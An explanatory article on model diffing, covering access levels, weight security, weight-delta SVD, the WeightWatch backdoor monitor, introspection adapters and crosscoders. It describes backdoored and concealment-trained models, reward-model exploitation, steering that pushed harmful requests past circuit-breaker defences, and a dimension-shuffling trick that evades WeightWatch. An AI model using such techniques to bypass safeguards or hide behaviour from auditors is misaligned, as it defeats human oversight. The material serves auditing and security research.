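# What Access Model Diffing Requires, and the Security of Weight Differences

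## What is model diffing, and what counts as access to a model?

Model diffing is the comparison of two versions of an AI model, usually from before and after a round of training, to find out what the training changed. It developed within interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks produce their outputs, and most of its methods read numbers from inside both versions. Companies that sell access to their most capable models keep the weights (the model's learned parameters) secret, so an analyst using these methods needs information from files that a security team wants nobody to have.

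### From pretraining to a fine-tune

The first stage of training a language model is pretraining, which adjusts the model's weights on an enormous quantity of text so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Supervised fine-tuning usually follows, using examples of the answers the developer wants. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, people or another program score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Diffing can compare any two checkpoints, but it usually compares a base model, saved before a given round of training, with the fine-tune that round produced.

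Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) argue in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* that the change made by fine-tuning should be easier to understand than the whole model, because fine-tuning typically takes far less computation than pretraining and makes narrower changes. Many problems also arise during fine-tuning. Their example is an OpenAI update that made a model absurdly sycophantic, where comparing the models' internals might have caught the problem before release. They add that base models can probably be sycophantic too, and that fine-tuning likely changes how often they are and what triggers it. The argument about computation is weaker when a developer uses a lot of it for reinforcement learning, because there is then a bigger change to explain.

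*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) shows what an answer might look like. It tests the hypothesis that training a base model to reason at length before responding teaches it when to use reasoning steps it already has. The test is to build the difference between the two models by hand from interpretable parts and measure how much of the fine-tuned model's performance this recovers.

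Definitions of model diffing vary a little. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, define it as a search for differences in features (internal representations of concepts) or circuits (parts of a network that jointly carry out a computation). Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, also apply the term to comparisons of behaviour. The broader definition is better for a question about access because the narrower one already implies that the analyst needs a model's internals.

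### A worked example

Suppose one layer of a model has four weights, in a 2-by-2 matrix, and fine-tuning nudges all four:

```
base model      fine-tune       weight delta
[ 2   1 ]       [ 2.1  1.2 ]    [ 0.1  0.2 ]
[ 0   1 ]       [ 0.2  1.4 ]    [ 0.2  0.4 ]
```

The weight delta is the fine-tune's weights minus the base model's, entry by entry. For the input (3, 1), the base model computes 2×3 + 1×1 = 7 and 0×3 + 1×1 = 1, while the fine-tune computes 7.5 and 2. The outputs differ by (0.5, 1), which equals the delta multiplied by the same input.

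Numbers that a model computes afresh for each text are its activations; the weights stay fixed while it runs. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, diffing methods mostly read the residual stream, a running vector at each token that every layer reads from and adds to. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, with normalisation left out:

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

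Here h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ, Attn is the attention part, which moves information between tokens, and MLP is the part that processes each token separately. The vector h′_ℓ is the stream after attention has added its output. Because each layer adds to the stream, a late activation in a fine-tuned model carries the effects of weight changes in all the layers before it.

After the last layer, the model turns this vector into logits, one raw score for each token it could produce next. If the toy layer is the last one and its two outputs are the logits for "yes" and "no", then one model's logits of 7 and 1 give "no" a probability of 0.25%, and the other's logits of 7.5 and 2 give it 0.41%. Someone who sees the logits can tell the models apart with one run of each, but someone who sees only the answers gets "yes" nearly every time from both, and would need something like 20,000 answers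 from each to tell them apart with an ordinary statistical test.

The two versions give the same output on some inputs. For example, both return (3, −1) when given (2, −1), so this layer's outputs on that input can't reveal that any training happened. The delta reveals the training without any input, but its four small numbers carry no information about which inputs the model will receive in use.

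The second row of this delta is twice the first, so the whole matrix equals the column (1, 2) times the row (0.1, 0.2). Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts the delta to this kind of structure by leaving the original matrix unchanged and training two thin matrices whose product is the delta. This saves nothing for a 2-by-2 matrix, but for a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix the simplest LoRA delta takes 2,000 numbers instead of a million. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) lists LoRA among the cheaper ways to adapt a model, which may reduce performance.

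Real activations are harder to read than these, since a single number in the vector often contributes to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites one model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry, called a latent, ideally corresponds to one concept. Dumas and colleagues trained an SAE on a chat model's activations minus its base model's, so that the dictionary described only what had changed. A crosscoder instead learns one dictionary for both models.

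### The ladder of access

The minimum level of access is sampled text, which any chatbot user gets. This is enough for some diffing. Kempf and colleagues tested a method in which a language model describes how two models' behaviour differs. The method did about as well as an SAE-based one and typically found more abstract differences.

The next level of access is to logits, the model's scores for possible next tokens. *Diff Mining* (2026) first computes how the fine-tune's logits differ from the base model's at each point in a set of texts. It then pools those differences into a ranked list of tokens, from which a reader can try to guess the purpose of the fine-tuning. Whether outsiders can do this to a closed model depends on its API, the interface through which other programs send it requests. Solaiman and colleagues note that some APIs include logits and that the level of access varies.

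The next kind of access is reading activations, which requires running both models on the same texts and recording the internal vectors at matching places. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Delta-Crosscoder* with ten model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a known odd behaviour to test whether a method can find it.

Writing activations is a separate permission. In steering, the analyst adds a chosen vector v, scaled by a strength α, to the activations during a run, so that h becomes h + αv, and observes the output. Diffing needs steering to check its findings. Barez and colleagues give the example of an SAE latent for "confessing previous faults" that appears in the fine-tune but not in the original. The latent's presence does not establish that the fine-tune uses it, and its absence from the original does not show that the original lacks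 any representation that could steer it the same way. If steering along the latent's direction reliably changes the behaviour, that is evidence of causal influence, though not a full account of the mechanism.

Gradients and training require more access than steering. A gradient gives the rate at which an output changes as each weight or activation changes. In the toy layer, with input (3, 1), raising the bottom-left weight by 0.01 raises the second output by 0.03. Training uses gradients to update weights, and some diffing methods also involve training. Barez and colleagues describe one that fits a correction to the base model's MLPs until they reproduce those of the fine-tuned model. A developer can also offer fine-tuning through an API, where the customer supplies data and the developer's machines update the weights.

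The last two levels of access are the weight delta and the full weights. Methods that work on the delta can be as simple as measuring how large it is in each part of the network. With the full weights of both models, an analyst can do everything the lower levels allow. The problem is that they can do it on private hardware with nobody watching. Solaiman and colleagues observe that the host of a remote API can monitor it, limit its rate of use and block a user at any time, whereas a model on somebody's own machines is hard or impossible to monitor.

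This ordering of access levels is only approximate. A developer can sell fine-tuning without exposing any activations, and the delta's place in the order depends on whether the base model is public. Anyone with the delta can add it to a public base to get the fine-tuned model, but the delta alone does not make a working model if the base is secret.

### Why developers guard the weights

The usual reference on weight security is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND that drew on interviews with more than thirty experts. Its case rests on training a model costing far more than running a stolen one. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights avoids the training cost and needs only the model's architecture, which is harder to keep secret, and the computing power to run it,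 which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief can also ignore the developer's restrictions and monitoring.

RAND identified 38 attack methods and defined five security levels, each by the kind of attacker it should stop. The measures on the right are the few that most affect how an analyst could work.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
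| SL1 | Amateurs | Access control; basic encryption |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers; monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Access only through software interfaces that make copying harder |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Hardware limits on output rate; confidential computing, which shields data from the rest of the machine during use |
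| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, outside production use; strict limits on what even approved staff can take out |

The experts agreed about the lower security levels but much less about the upper ones. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with authorised access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND suggested that tighter interfaces would ease this conflict, and this option matters most for diffing. RAND also judged SL5 unachievable at the time.

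Later work uses the same scale. In a follow-up, RAND extended the approach to algorithmic insights, the design knowledge in code, documents and people's heads. IFP, a think tank, published a proposal for a national sprint towards SL5, the top level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), is the most detailed successor and turns SL5 into specific controls. It comes from a non-profit task force that wants AI developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

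### Touching the weights and holding them

Discussions of access often merge the question of whether a computation must use the weights with the question of whether a person must have a copy of them. Every rung of the ladder involves a computation that uses the weights, since a chatbot needs them to produce even one word. Nobody outside the server needs a copy for any rung up to and including gradients and training. Even the weight delta can stay on the server if a program there subtracts one checkpoint from the other and returns only a statistic.

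This distinction reconciles two statements that seem to conflict. RAND wrote that "most use cases do not require flexible read access to the full weights". Thiergart and colleagues list mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, among the operations that do require direct access to weights. They propose running it inside a "Weight Enclave", an isolated network within a single facility, where only approved and cryptographically signed code may run. The code can access the weights there while the researcher works elsewhere. This would make exploratory research less convenient, because researchers rewrite scripts all day and each new script would need testing and signing before it ran.

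In a mediated job, the analyst submits or selects a program, the program runs beside the weights on a protected server, and only approved results come back. An output budget adds a limit on how much data a job or a user may take out. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, needs at least 810 gigabytes of memory in its original 16-bit format. At one gigabyte a day, removing an uncompressed copy would take more than two years. RAND's experts argued heatedly over such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and little burden on legitimate users, while others thought them both ineffective and severely harmful to legitimate work.

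Thiergart and colleagues would enforce the cap in hardware, so that it holds even if an intrusion goes unnoticed. They state that this approach assumes the model is much larger than the outputs people need; where it isn't, other controls are needed. Diffing can quickly break that assumption. Llama 3.1 405B has a residual stream of 16,384 numbers per token, or about 33 kilobytes at 16 bits each, so the activations from one layer over 25 million tokens take up as much space as the model itself. Exporting that much data to train an SAE outside the enclave would exceed any cap low enough to protect the weights. If the SAE is trained inside the enclave, the analyst can export just a short list of latents, with a few example texts for each.

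## What does analysing the weight difference itself require?

Subtracting one checkpoint from another is easy, but the result has as many numbers as the model has parameters. Methods for interpreting this weight difference either decompose its matrices or apply it in a running model and observe the effects.

### Taking one matrix apart

Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple pieces, ordered from the largest to the smallest. For the delta ΔW of one weight matrix:

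ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each piece, the right vector v is a unit vector in the layer's input space, the left vector u is a unit vector in its output space, and the singular value σ is non-negative. When the layer receives an activation a, each piece adds σ(v·a)u to the output. So v determines which input pattern triggers the change, u the direction in which the output moves, and σ the strength.

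The 2-by-2 delta in the previous section has only one piece, because its second row is twice its first. Its vectors u and v are both (0.45, 0.89), matching only because this delta is symmetric, and σ is 0.5. The input (3, 1) has an overlap of 2.24 with v. Multiplying that overlap by 0.5 and then by u gives the change of (0.5, 1). The input (2, −1) has no overlap with v, which is why both versions of the layer gave the same output for it.

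A delta from a real fine-tune can have thousands of pieces per matrix, and the hope is that the first few account for most of the new behaviour. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) gives a reason to expect this. If training adjusts a matrix using a single input v, every gradient step adds some column times the row vᵀ. The sum of these steps is also one column times vᵀ, so the delta has a single piece however long training lasts. Real training uses many inputs, so this is only an intuition. The paper also cites Jain et al. (2024), who found that safety fine-tuning changed activations most along the top singular vectors of the delta.

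### Adding and subtracting whole deltas

An analyst can also leave the delta in one piece and change how much of it the model gets. This is task arithmetic, which Zhong and Raghunathan credit to Ilharco and colleagues (2023). With θ for all of a model's weights and τ for the whole delta:

θ_new = θ_base + λτ

Setting λ to 0 gives the base model and setting it to 1 gives the fine-tune. A value above 1 exaggerates the effect of the training, and a negative value pushes the model in the opposite direction. In the toy layer with input (3, 1), a λ of 0.5 gives (7.25, 1.5) and a λ of −1 gives (6.5, 0). The output of a single linear layer changes in exact proportion to the change in λ, but the output of a whole transformer doesn't, so finding the effect of a given λ requires building the new model and testing it.

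Ilharco and colleagues used such sums to add abilities to vision models and remove abilities from them. Cao and colleagues (2025) added the delta from one model's instruction training to another model of the same architecture that had not had this training, and the behaviour carried over.

Scaling the delta by a factor λ can test whether the delta is responsible for a behaviour, but only one the analyst already has in mind. For example, if sycophancy rises with λ and falls when λ is negative, the delta is probably the source.

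### Monitoring activations along the delta's directions

WeightWatch, the method Zhong and Raghunathan propose in *Watch the Weights*, is meant to catch behaviours that nobody has anticipated. Its main target is the backdoor, a hidden trigger phrase that makes a model abandon its safety training. An SAE learns only from the texts it is trained on, and an auditor looking for an unknown trigger has no texts that contain it. The paper cites a benchmark that measured how well SAEs detect a concept. Their F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, fell from 0.702 to 0.239 when positive examples went from half of the data to 1%.

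The method compares two matrices in every layer, the attention output projection and the MLP down-projection. For each, the program subtracts the base model's matrix from the fine-tune's and runs an SVD on the difference. It keeps the 20 left singular vectors with the largest singular values and discards the right singular vectors. Both matrices write directly into the residual stream, so the left vectors are directions in the residual stream. These are called the behavioural vectors, and there are 40 per layer, or 1,280 in a 32-layer model such as Llama 2 7B.

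The fine-tuned model then runs on ordinary traffic. After each layer, the program computes the cosine similarity (how closely two directions agree, from −1 to 1) between each token's activation and each behavioural vector. It records the lowest and highest similarity for each vector, separately for the user's tokens and the assistant's. If a new text produces a value more than 0.01 outside any of these ranges, the program flags the text and widens the range. It ignores the last three layers for numerical reasons.

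False alarms become rarer as traffic accumulates. Given n texts from the same source, the newest has a 1/n chance of setting a record high on a given direction and the same chance of setting a record low, so the false alarm rate across t directions is at most about 2t/n. With 1,160 monitored directions and 45,000 texts, this limit is about 5%, before counting the user and assistant ranges separately. The measured rates were below 1%, presumably because an unusual text tends to set several records at once.

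To steer, the program removes the activation a's component along a flagged vector u, leaving a − (a·u)u. In the toy layer with input (3, 1), this changes the fine-tune's output from (7.5, 2) to (5.2, −2.6), and the base model's output from (7, 1) to the same value. The result differs from the base model's original output because steering also removes the base model's own component along u.

### How well the vectors work

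Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method on nine kinds of backdoored model, all built on Llama 2 7B. They report that it flagged 93% to 100% of completions with the trigger, with false alarms below 1%, but in their detailed results it caught only 67% for a LoRA model with three alternative triggers. They attribute this to two of the triggers, "2024" and "OpenAI", being common in ordinary traffic. However, the method still caught only 70% for a model retrained with rarer triggers, although that model was also somewhat incoherent.

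How the test models were trained also affects the results. For one type of trigger, the method flagged 56% of completions from an earlier batch of fully fine-tuned models, which were trained on poor data and often wrote nonsense. For the same type of trigger, it flagged all completions from the more coherent models later trained on better data.

The paper has results at several levels of access for the five backdoored models that came from poisoned reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of triggered prompts that each method caught.

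| Model | SVD of the weight delta | SVD of the fine-tune's weights alone | Size of the activation difference | BEAT, a black-box method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trojan1 | 98.7% | 6.7% | 97.4% | 1.9% |
| trojan2 | 100% | 100% | 96.5% | 0.3% |
| trojan3 | 100% | 41.2% | 11.5% | 32.0% |
| trojan4 | 100% | 6.4% | 51.8% | 2.9% |
| trojan5 | 100% | 100% | 19.8% | 8.0% |
| False alarms | under 2% | about 10% | 2% | 2% |

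The second column matters most for access. Without the base model's weights, the method did perfectly on two models and no better than chance on two others, even with more false alarms allowed. The method in the third column uses both models' activations but measures only how far they moved in total. Zhong and Raghunathan think it fails because safety training and poisoning both move activations a long way, and a single number can't separate them.

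They also tested unlearning, fine-tuning meant to make a model forget something. The method flagged 91% of completions about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget the books, and 95% of completions on harmful topics in a "circuit breaker" model, whose training disrupts its internal representations of harmful content. It flagged only 36% for Zephyr-RMU, a model trained to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity.

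Steering partly reversed the unlearning in Zephyr-RMU. Unlearning had lowered the model's score on a test of hazardous biology from 63.7 to 31.2. Steering raised it to 56.2 at a setting with 8.5% false alarms, but only to 39.7 at 0.9% false alarms. Steering did not reverse the unlearning in the Harry Potter model, which named R.L. Stine as the author of the series while steered. With the circuit breaker model, steering plus a compliant opening phrase got 82% of harmful requests past the defences, compared with 0% for attacks that used an opening phrase without steering. A returned set of vectors could therefore be useful to an attacker.

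### Auditing commercial fine-tunes

In a third set of tests, Zhong and Raghunathan examined what the vectors could reveal about ordinary commercial training. They compared OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with their base models and ran each fine-tune on the same million transcripts. For each vector, they collected the transcripts with the highest and lowest similarities and had GPT-5.1 describe what these had in common in at most ten words.

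Some of the descriptions led to testable predictions. They mentioned emoji for 26 of Qwen's directions, one of OLMo's and two of Llama's. On 50 prompts that suited an emoji, Qwen used one in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The counts correctly predicted that Qwen would use emoji most, but put OLMo and Llama in the wrong order. The researchers also found, unexpectedly, that all three models had directions for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator.

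OLMo's training data is public, so Zhong and Raghunathan could check their findings against it. They found three directions for Midjourney, which appeared in roughly 0.1% of the sampled examples, but none for politics, which appeared in up to 3.7%. The number of directions is therefore a poor guide to how much data there was on a subject, and they recommend testing the model's behaviour instead. Many descriptions were also too vague to be useful. For each model, about half or more contained the word "multilingual".

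Extracting the vectors requires no data, but interpreting them took a million transcripts, so the paper's term "data-free" applies only to extraction. This kind of audit can't find a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the transcripts. The method is also easy to evade by shuffling the order of the fine-tune's internal dimensions, which leaves its behaviour unchanged but makes the subtraction meaningless, though the delta would then be suspiciously large.

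The SVD representation from *Watch the Weights* got much weaker results in a later comparison on a different task. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) tests whether a detector can identify whole checkpoints that came from harmful training. The representation's AUROC, the probability that a harmful checkpoint scores higher than a harmless one, was between 0.57 and 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing. It did worst when the two kinds of checkpoint had trained on the same prompts and differed only in whether the target answers complied or refused. The LoRAs changed only the query and value matrices of attention, neither of which writes directly into the residual stream, so this isn't a direct test of the original method.

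*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) compares base and instruction-tuned models without running them on any text. It applies SVD separately to each version's output matrix, which turns the final residual vector into logits. Each left singular vector has one number per token in the vocabulary, so an analyst can read the top-scoring tokens as words. The matrix was virtually the same in both versions of Gemma-2-2B, while in Qwen2.5-1.5B many clusters of symbols had become clusters of words in several languages. An unchanged output matrix doesn't rule out large changes in the rest of the network.

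### Training a model to describe its own delta

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) skip the decomposition and try to get an answer in English. A model already uses a delta whenever it runs with the delta applied, so their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT), doesn't need a separate network to read millions of numbers. They apply the delta to the model and train a second LoRA, the DIT adapter, to make the combined model describe what the delta changed.

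This training needs deltas with known descriptions, so Goel and colleagues made 4,760 of them. Each was a rank-1 LoRA on the same base model, trained with its own hidden topic, such as the NBA. When a prompt began with the right three-digit code, the model worked the topic into its answer. For all other prompts, the LoRA's training penalised any departure from the base model's behaviour. They used 4,660 of these LoRAs to train a rank-16 adapter and kept 100 for testing. At each step of the adapter's training, they attached it to a fine-tuned model, asked "What topic were you trained on?" and adjusted only the adapter to make the correct answer more likely.

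A language model scored the guesses from 1 (little or no relation to the true topic) to 5 (nearly identical). On Qwen3-4B, DIT averaged 4.76. The black-box comparison, in which another model guessed the topic from answers to 20 ordinary questions, averaged 1.38. When the secret code was placed before every question, the black-box score rose to 4.73, so the adapter did about as well as an investigator who already knew the code. Across five small models, DIT scored between 4.14 and 4.82. An AI agent that could question both the base model and the fine-tune did worse than the method that used 20 fixed questions.

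DIT's lead was smaller on a second task. Goel and colleagues trained each LoRA on 100 news stories written from a single headline, then had an adapter recover the headline. The adapter scored 4.22 on Qwen3-4B, compared with 3.65 for asking the fine-tuned model for a story and summarising it. The large gap on the first task depended on the secret code, which kept ordinary questions from revealing the behaviour.

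An adapter trained only on rank-1 LoRAs also worked on LoRAs up to rank 64. Results for full-parameter fine-tunes were mixed, averaging 4.58 on Gemma3-4B but only 2.75 on Qwen3-4B, where 31% of guesses got the top score and 43% got the bottom one. The Qwen fine-tunes also revealed their topic less readily when asked a single question with the code (1.88, against 3.28 for the rank-1 LoRAs), so the behaviour itself may have been weaker. Raising the adapter's rank above 16 didn't help.

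The most serious limitation is that an adapter trained for one task did not help with the other. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on news headlines and the news adapter scored 1.22 on topics, about what a direct question gets with no adapter. DIT also never recovered a trigger. Goel and colleagues trained another adapter to report the three-digit code, and it got none right in 100 attempts on each of five models. They suspect that naming a trigger is inherently harder than naming a behaviour, because the model has to work backwards through whatever circuit recognises the code instead of just producing something like the behaviour.

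Training the LoRAs was cheap at this scale. Each Qwen3-4B LoRA took 29 seconds on one H100 graphics processor, so all 4,760 would take about 38 hours and cost around $77 at the paper's prices, not counting the training data or the adapter. Using a quarter as many LoRAs gave almost the same score. But the adapter only works with the base model it was trained for, so a developer would have to repeat the process for each new base model, and a large one would need far more hardware.

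### Broader training and real fine-tunes

Goel and colleagues guessed that more varied training would help an adapter generalise to new behaviours, and later work supports this. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Llama 3.3 70B. They trained their main adapter on about 600 fine-tunes from six categories of behaviour, including backdoors and harmful role-play, then added a second stage of training that favoured accurate reports over invented ones. They consider model size the most important factor. In a separate test on Qwen3 models, accuracy on held-out behaviours rose from 38% with 0.6 billion parameters to 77% with 14 billion.

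They tested it on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were trained not to confess to them. An AI investigator with the adapter identified the behaviour in 59% of attempts. An attempt counted as successful if any of its ten guesses was right. The best alternative that used a model's internals reached 44%, but a black-box method reached 53%, so access to the weights added six percentage points.

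The adapter was also better at reporting behaviours than their causes. For nine models trained to comply with harmful requests in a cipher, it reported the missing refusals in 58% of runs but never mentioned the cipher. For a model trained to exploit the biases of its reward model (the program that scores answers in reinforcement learning), it named 16 of 52 behaviours but not the goal behind them. Training had instilled 15 of the 16 directly, and the model had generalised to the other one. Shenoy and colleagues also tested behaviours that were already in the base model when they trained the adapter. The adapter reported these in 8% to 10% of answers, compared with 22% to 26% when a later fine-tune added the same behaviours.

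All of these fine-tunes had deliberately implanted behaviours. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) looked for unintended side effects in 213 fine-tunes from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. They ran 1,523 safety-test prompts on the fine-tunes and their base models, and trained an adapter to describe whether each fine-tune had become safer or riskier in 13 categories.

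Yoshida and colleagues also designed their adapter to receive the base model's contribution and the delta's separately at each layer, whereas in DIT the two are already mixed when they reach the adapter. For the toy layer with input (3, 1), their adapter would receive (7, 1) from the base and (0.5, 1) from the delta, not just their sum. This generally worked better than the standard design, including on fine-tunes and safety categories absent from training. It requires the delta to exist as a separate part of the running model, which is normal for a LoRA, but a developer would have to arrange it for a full fine-tune.

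### What each method reads and returns

| Method | Weights it uses | What else has to run | What the analyst looks at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | All the weights of both models | The altered model, on test questions | Test scores |
| WeightWatch | Two matrices per layer from both models | The fine-tune, on ordinary texts, while a program reads its activations | Vectors, flagged texts or ten-word descriptions |
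| *Secret Dictionary* | One output matrix from each model | Nothing | Lists of words |
| DIT | The base model for training the adapter; the fine-tune for using it | Thousands of small training runs on the same base, then training of the adapter | A phrase or a sentence |
| Yoshida and colleagues' adapter | The base model, with the delta as a separate part | Safety tests on all 213 fine-tunes and their base models, then training of the adapter | A short description of the change in safety |

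The results are far smaller than the weights they come from. For Llama 2 7B, the matrices that WeightWatch compares take up about 4 gigabytes per model in BF16, a 16-bit number format, while the resulting 1,280 vectors take up about 10 megabytes. The DIT adapter's answer can be as short as "Harlem Renaissance".

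## What does a crosscoder need from the two models?

A crosscoder compares two models' activations on the same texts, so it needs recordings of those activations but not the models' weight files. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). They used it first to follow concepts across the layers of one model and then to compare models. They called their results preliminary, and later researchers have substantially changed the training objective.

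### One dictionary for two models

At each token, a program records both models' residual streams after one chosen layer, usually near the middle. The crosscoder's encoder combines the two vectors, h_base and h_chat, into one activation f for each latent:

f = ReLU(e_base·h_base + e_chat·h_chat + b)

Here e_base and e_chat are the latent's two encoder vectors, b is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The latent fires equally strongly for both models but has a separate decoder vector for each. Summing over all latents gives approximations of the two original vectors:

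ĥ_base = Σ f·d_base + c_base

ĥ_chat = Σ f·d_chat + c_chat

The training loss adds the two approximation errors to a penalty that keeps most latents at zero on any given token:

L = ‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² + μ Σ f(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

The bars stand for the length of a vector, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. This is an L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to the size of each contribution.

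*Open source replication of Anthropic's crosscoder paper* describes the procedure as essentially training an SAE on the two vectors joined end to end, with the main difference being the penalty. Suppose a latent's chat decoder has length 1 and its base decoder has length 0.1. The crosscoder's penalty adds the two lengths, so setting the base decoder to zero reduces it by 0.1. An ordinary SAE penalty uses the length of the joined vector, so the same change reduces it by only 0.005. The crosscoder's training therefore pushes small decoders to zero much harder, which makes latents that belong to one model easier to spot.

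The toy layer from the earlier sections shows how this works. For the input (3, 1), the base model computed (7, 1) and the fine-tune computed (7.5, 2). Two latents can reproduce both:

| Latent | Activation | Base decoder | Fine-tune decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.07 | (0.99, 0.14) | (0.99, 0.14) |
| B | 1.12 | (0, 0) | (0.45, 0.89) |

Latent A alone gives the base model's vector, (7, 1). Adding latent B's contribution gives the fine-tuned model's vector, (7.5, 2). B's encoder can compute B's activation of 1.12 by subtracting the base model's vector from the fine-tuned model's and measuring how far the difference extends along the direction (0.45, 0.89).

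SVD extracted this same direction from the weight delta, but the crosscoder finds it from activations alone. The disadvantage is that the result depends on the training texts. The two versions agree on the input (2, −1), and latent B stays at zero there, so a crosscoder trained only on texts that produce this input would have no difference to learn from.

### Which model a latent belongs to

The lengths of a latent's two decoders indicate which model uses it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, put the comparison on a scale from 0 to 1:

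Δ_norm = ½ [(‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖) + 1]

They class a latent as base-only if it scores below 0.1, shared if it scores between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it scores above 0.9. In the toy example, A scores 0.5 and B scores 1.

Lindsey and colleagues used relative decoder lengths to compare Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model. Their crosscoder's million latents fell into three clear groups: shared, specific to the base model and specific to the fine-tune. Each model had between four and five thousand latents of its own. For nearly all the shared latents, the two decoders pointed in similar directions. A few thousand had decoders with little or even negative correlation, and the researchers suspected that in these cases the fine-tune was using an existing concept in a new way.

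Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that most of the latents specific to one model were hard to interpret. These latents tended to fire on many tokens and mix several concepts.

### How the L1 penalty creates false differences

Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which the L1 penalty can make a shared concept look unique to the chat model. They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model's activations and 0.3 in the base model's, and μ is 0.8. A contribution of size c to the chat reconstruction gives a loss of (1 − c)² + 0.8c, which is lowest at c = 0.6. For the base model the loss is (0.3 − c)² + 0.8c, which is lowest at c = 0. The base decoder therefore shrinks to zero and the latent scores 1, even though the base model represents the concept.

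In latent decoupling, a base-only latent and a chat-only latent replace a single shared latent. If a shared latent fires at strength 2 and both its decoders have length 1, its penalty is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4, before multiplying by μ. Two separate latents with the same decoders, each firing at strength 2, would also have a total penalty of 2 + 2 = 4 and would reconstruct the same vectors. The loss is equal, so training can end with either.

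Minder and colleagues detect these errors with a check called latent scaling. For each supposedly chat-only latent, the check removes the latent from the crosscoder's reconstruction and calculates what multiple of the latent's chat contribution best fits the remaining error. It does this for both models, then divides the base model's multiple by the chat model's. This ratio is 0.3 in the shrinkage example and would be about 0 for a concept absent from the base model. A second ratio, calculated on the reconstructions instead of the errors, detects decoupling. They count a latent as truly chat-specific if the error ratio is below 0.2 and the reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

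The proposed remedy replaces the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which limits how many latents may fire. For a batch of n tokens, it multiplies each latent's activation by the sum of that latent's decoder lengths, keeps the n × k activations with the largest results, and sets the rest to zero. A small decoder no longer adds a penalty, which removes the pressure behind shrinkage. Splitting a shared concept now uses two of the n × k places instead of one, which discourages decoupling.

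Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Each dictionary had 73,728 latents, and about 100 of them were active on an average token.

| Class | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |

Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents failed the latent scaling test, but most of the 134 passed. The L1 dictionary also had 109 pairs of one chat-only and one base-only latent with nearly parallel decoders. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents fired mainly in different contexts, so some pairs may reflect a real change in when the model uses a concept.

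When the researchers took the BatchTopK crosscoder's 3,176 highest-scoring latents, more of them passed the test than in the L1 crosscoder, at every threshold they tried. Its smaller count therefore doesn't mean that it found fewer real differences. Without a penalty on decoder length, a latent can be mostly specific to the chat model and still keep a base decoder long enough to miss the 0.9 cutoff. The researchers saw the same pattern in Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B.

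An analyst who gets only results back from a protected server needs more than a list of chat-only latents, because the length of that list can change by a factor of 24 with the choice of training loss. The job should also run latent scaling and return the ratios. Latent scaling took another pass over 50 million tokens.

### What the chat-only latents do

The 134 latents were mostly easy to interpret. Some fired on requests for harmful instructions, others on false statements by the user, questions about the model's feelings, jokes or requests for a summary. To test whether such latents influence the output, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations, added the contributions of selected latents, and fed the result into the remaining layers of the chat model. They then used KL divergence to measure how far the resulting next-token probabilities were from the chat model's normal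 ones.

Adding all the latents closed 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% over roughly the first nine tokens. Of the 3,176 top latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half with the highest Δ_norm closed 50% of the gap over those early tokens, compared with 6% for the other half. In the L1 crosscoder, the half with the lowest Δ_norm closed slightly more of this gap than the half with the highest, so Δ_norm did not help identify the latents that mattered there.

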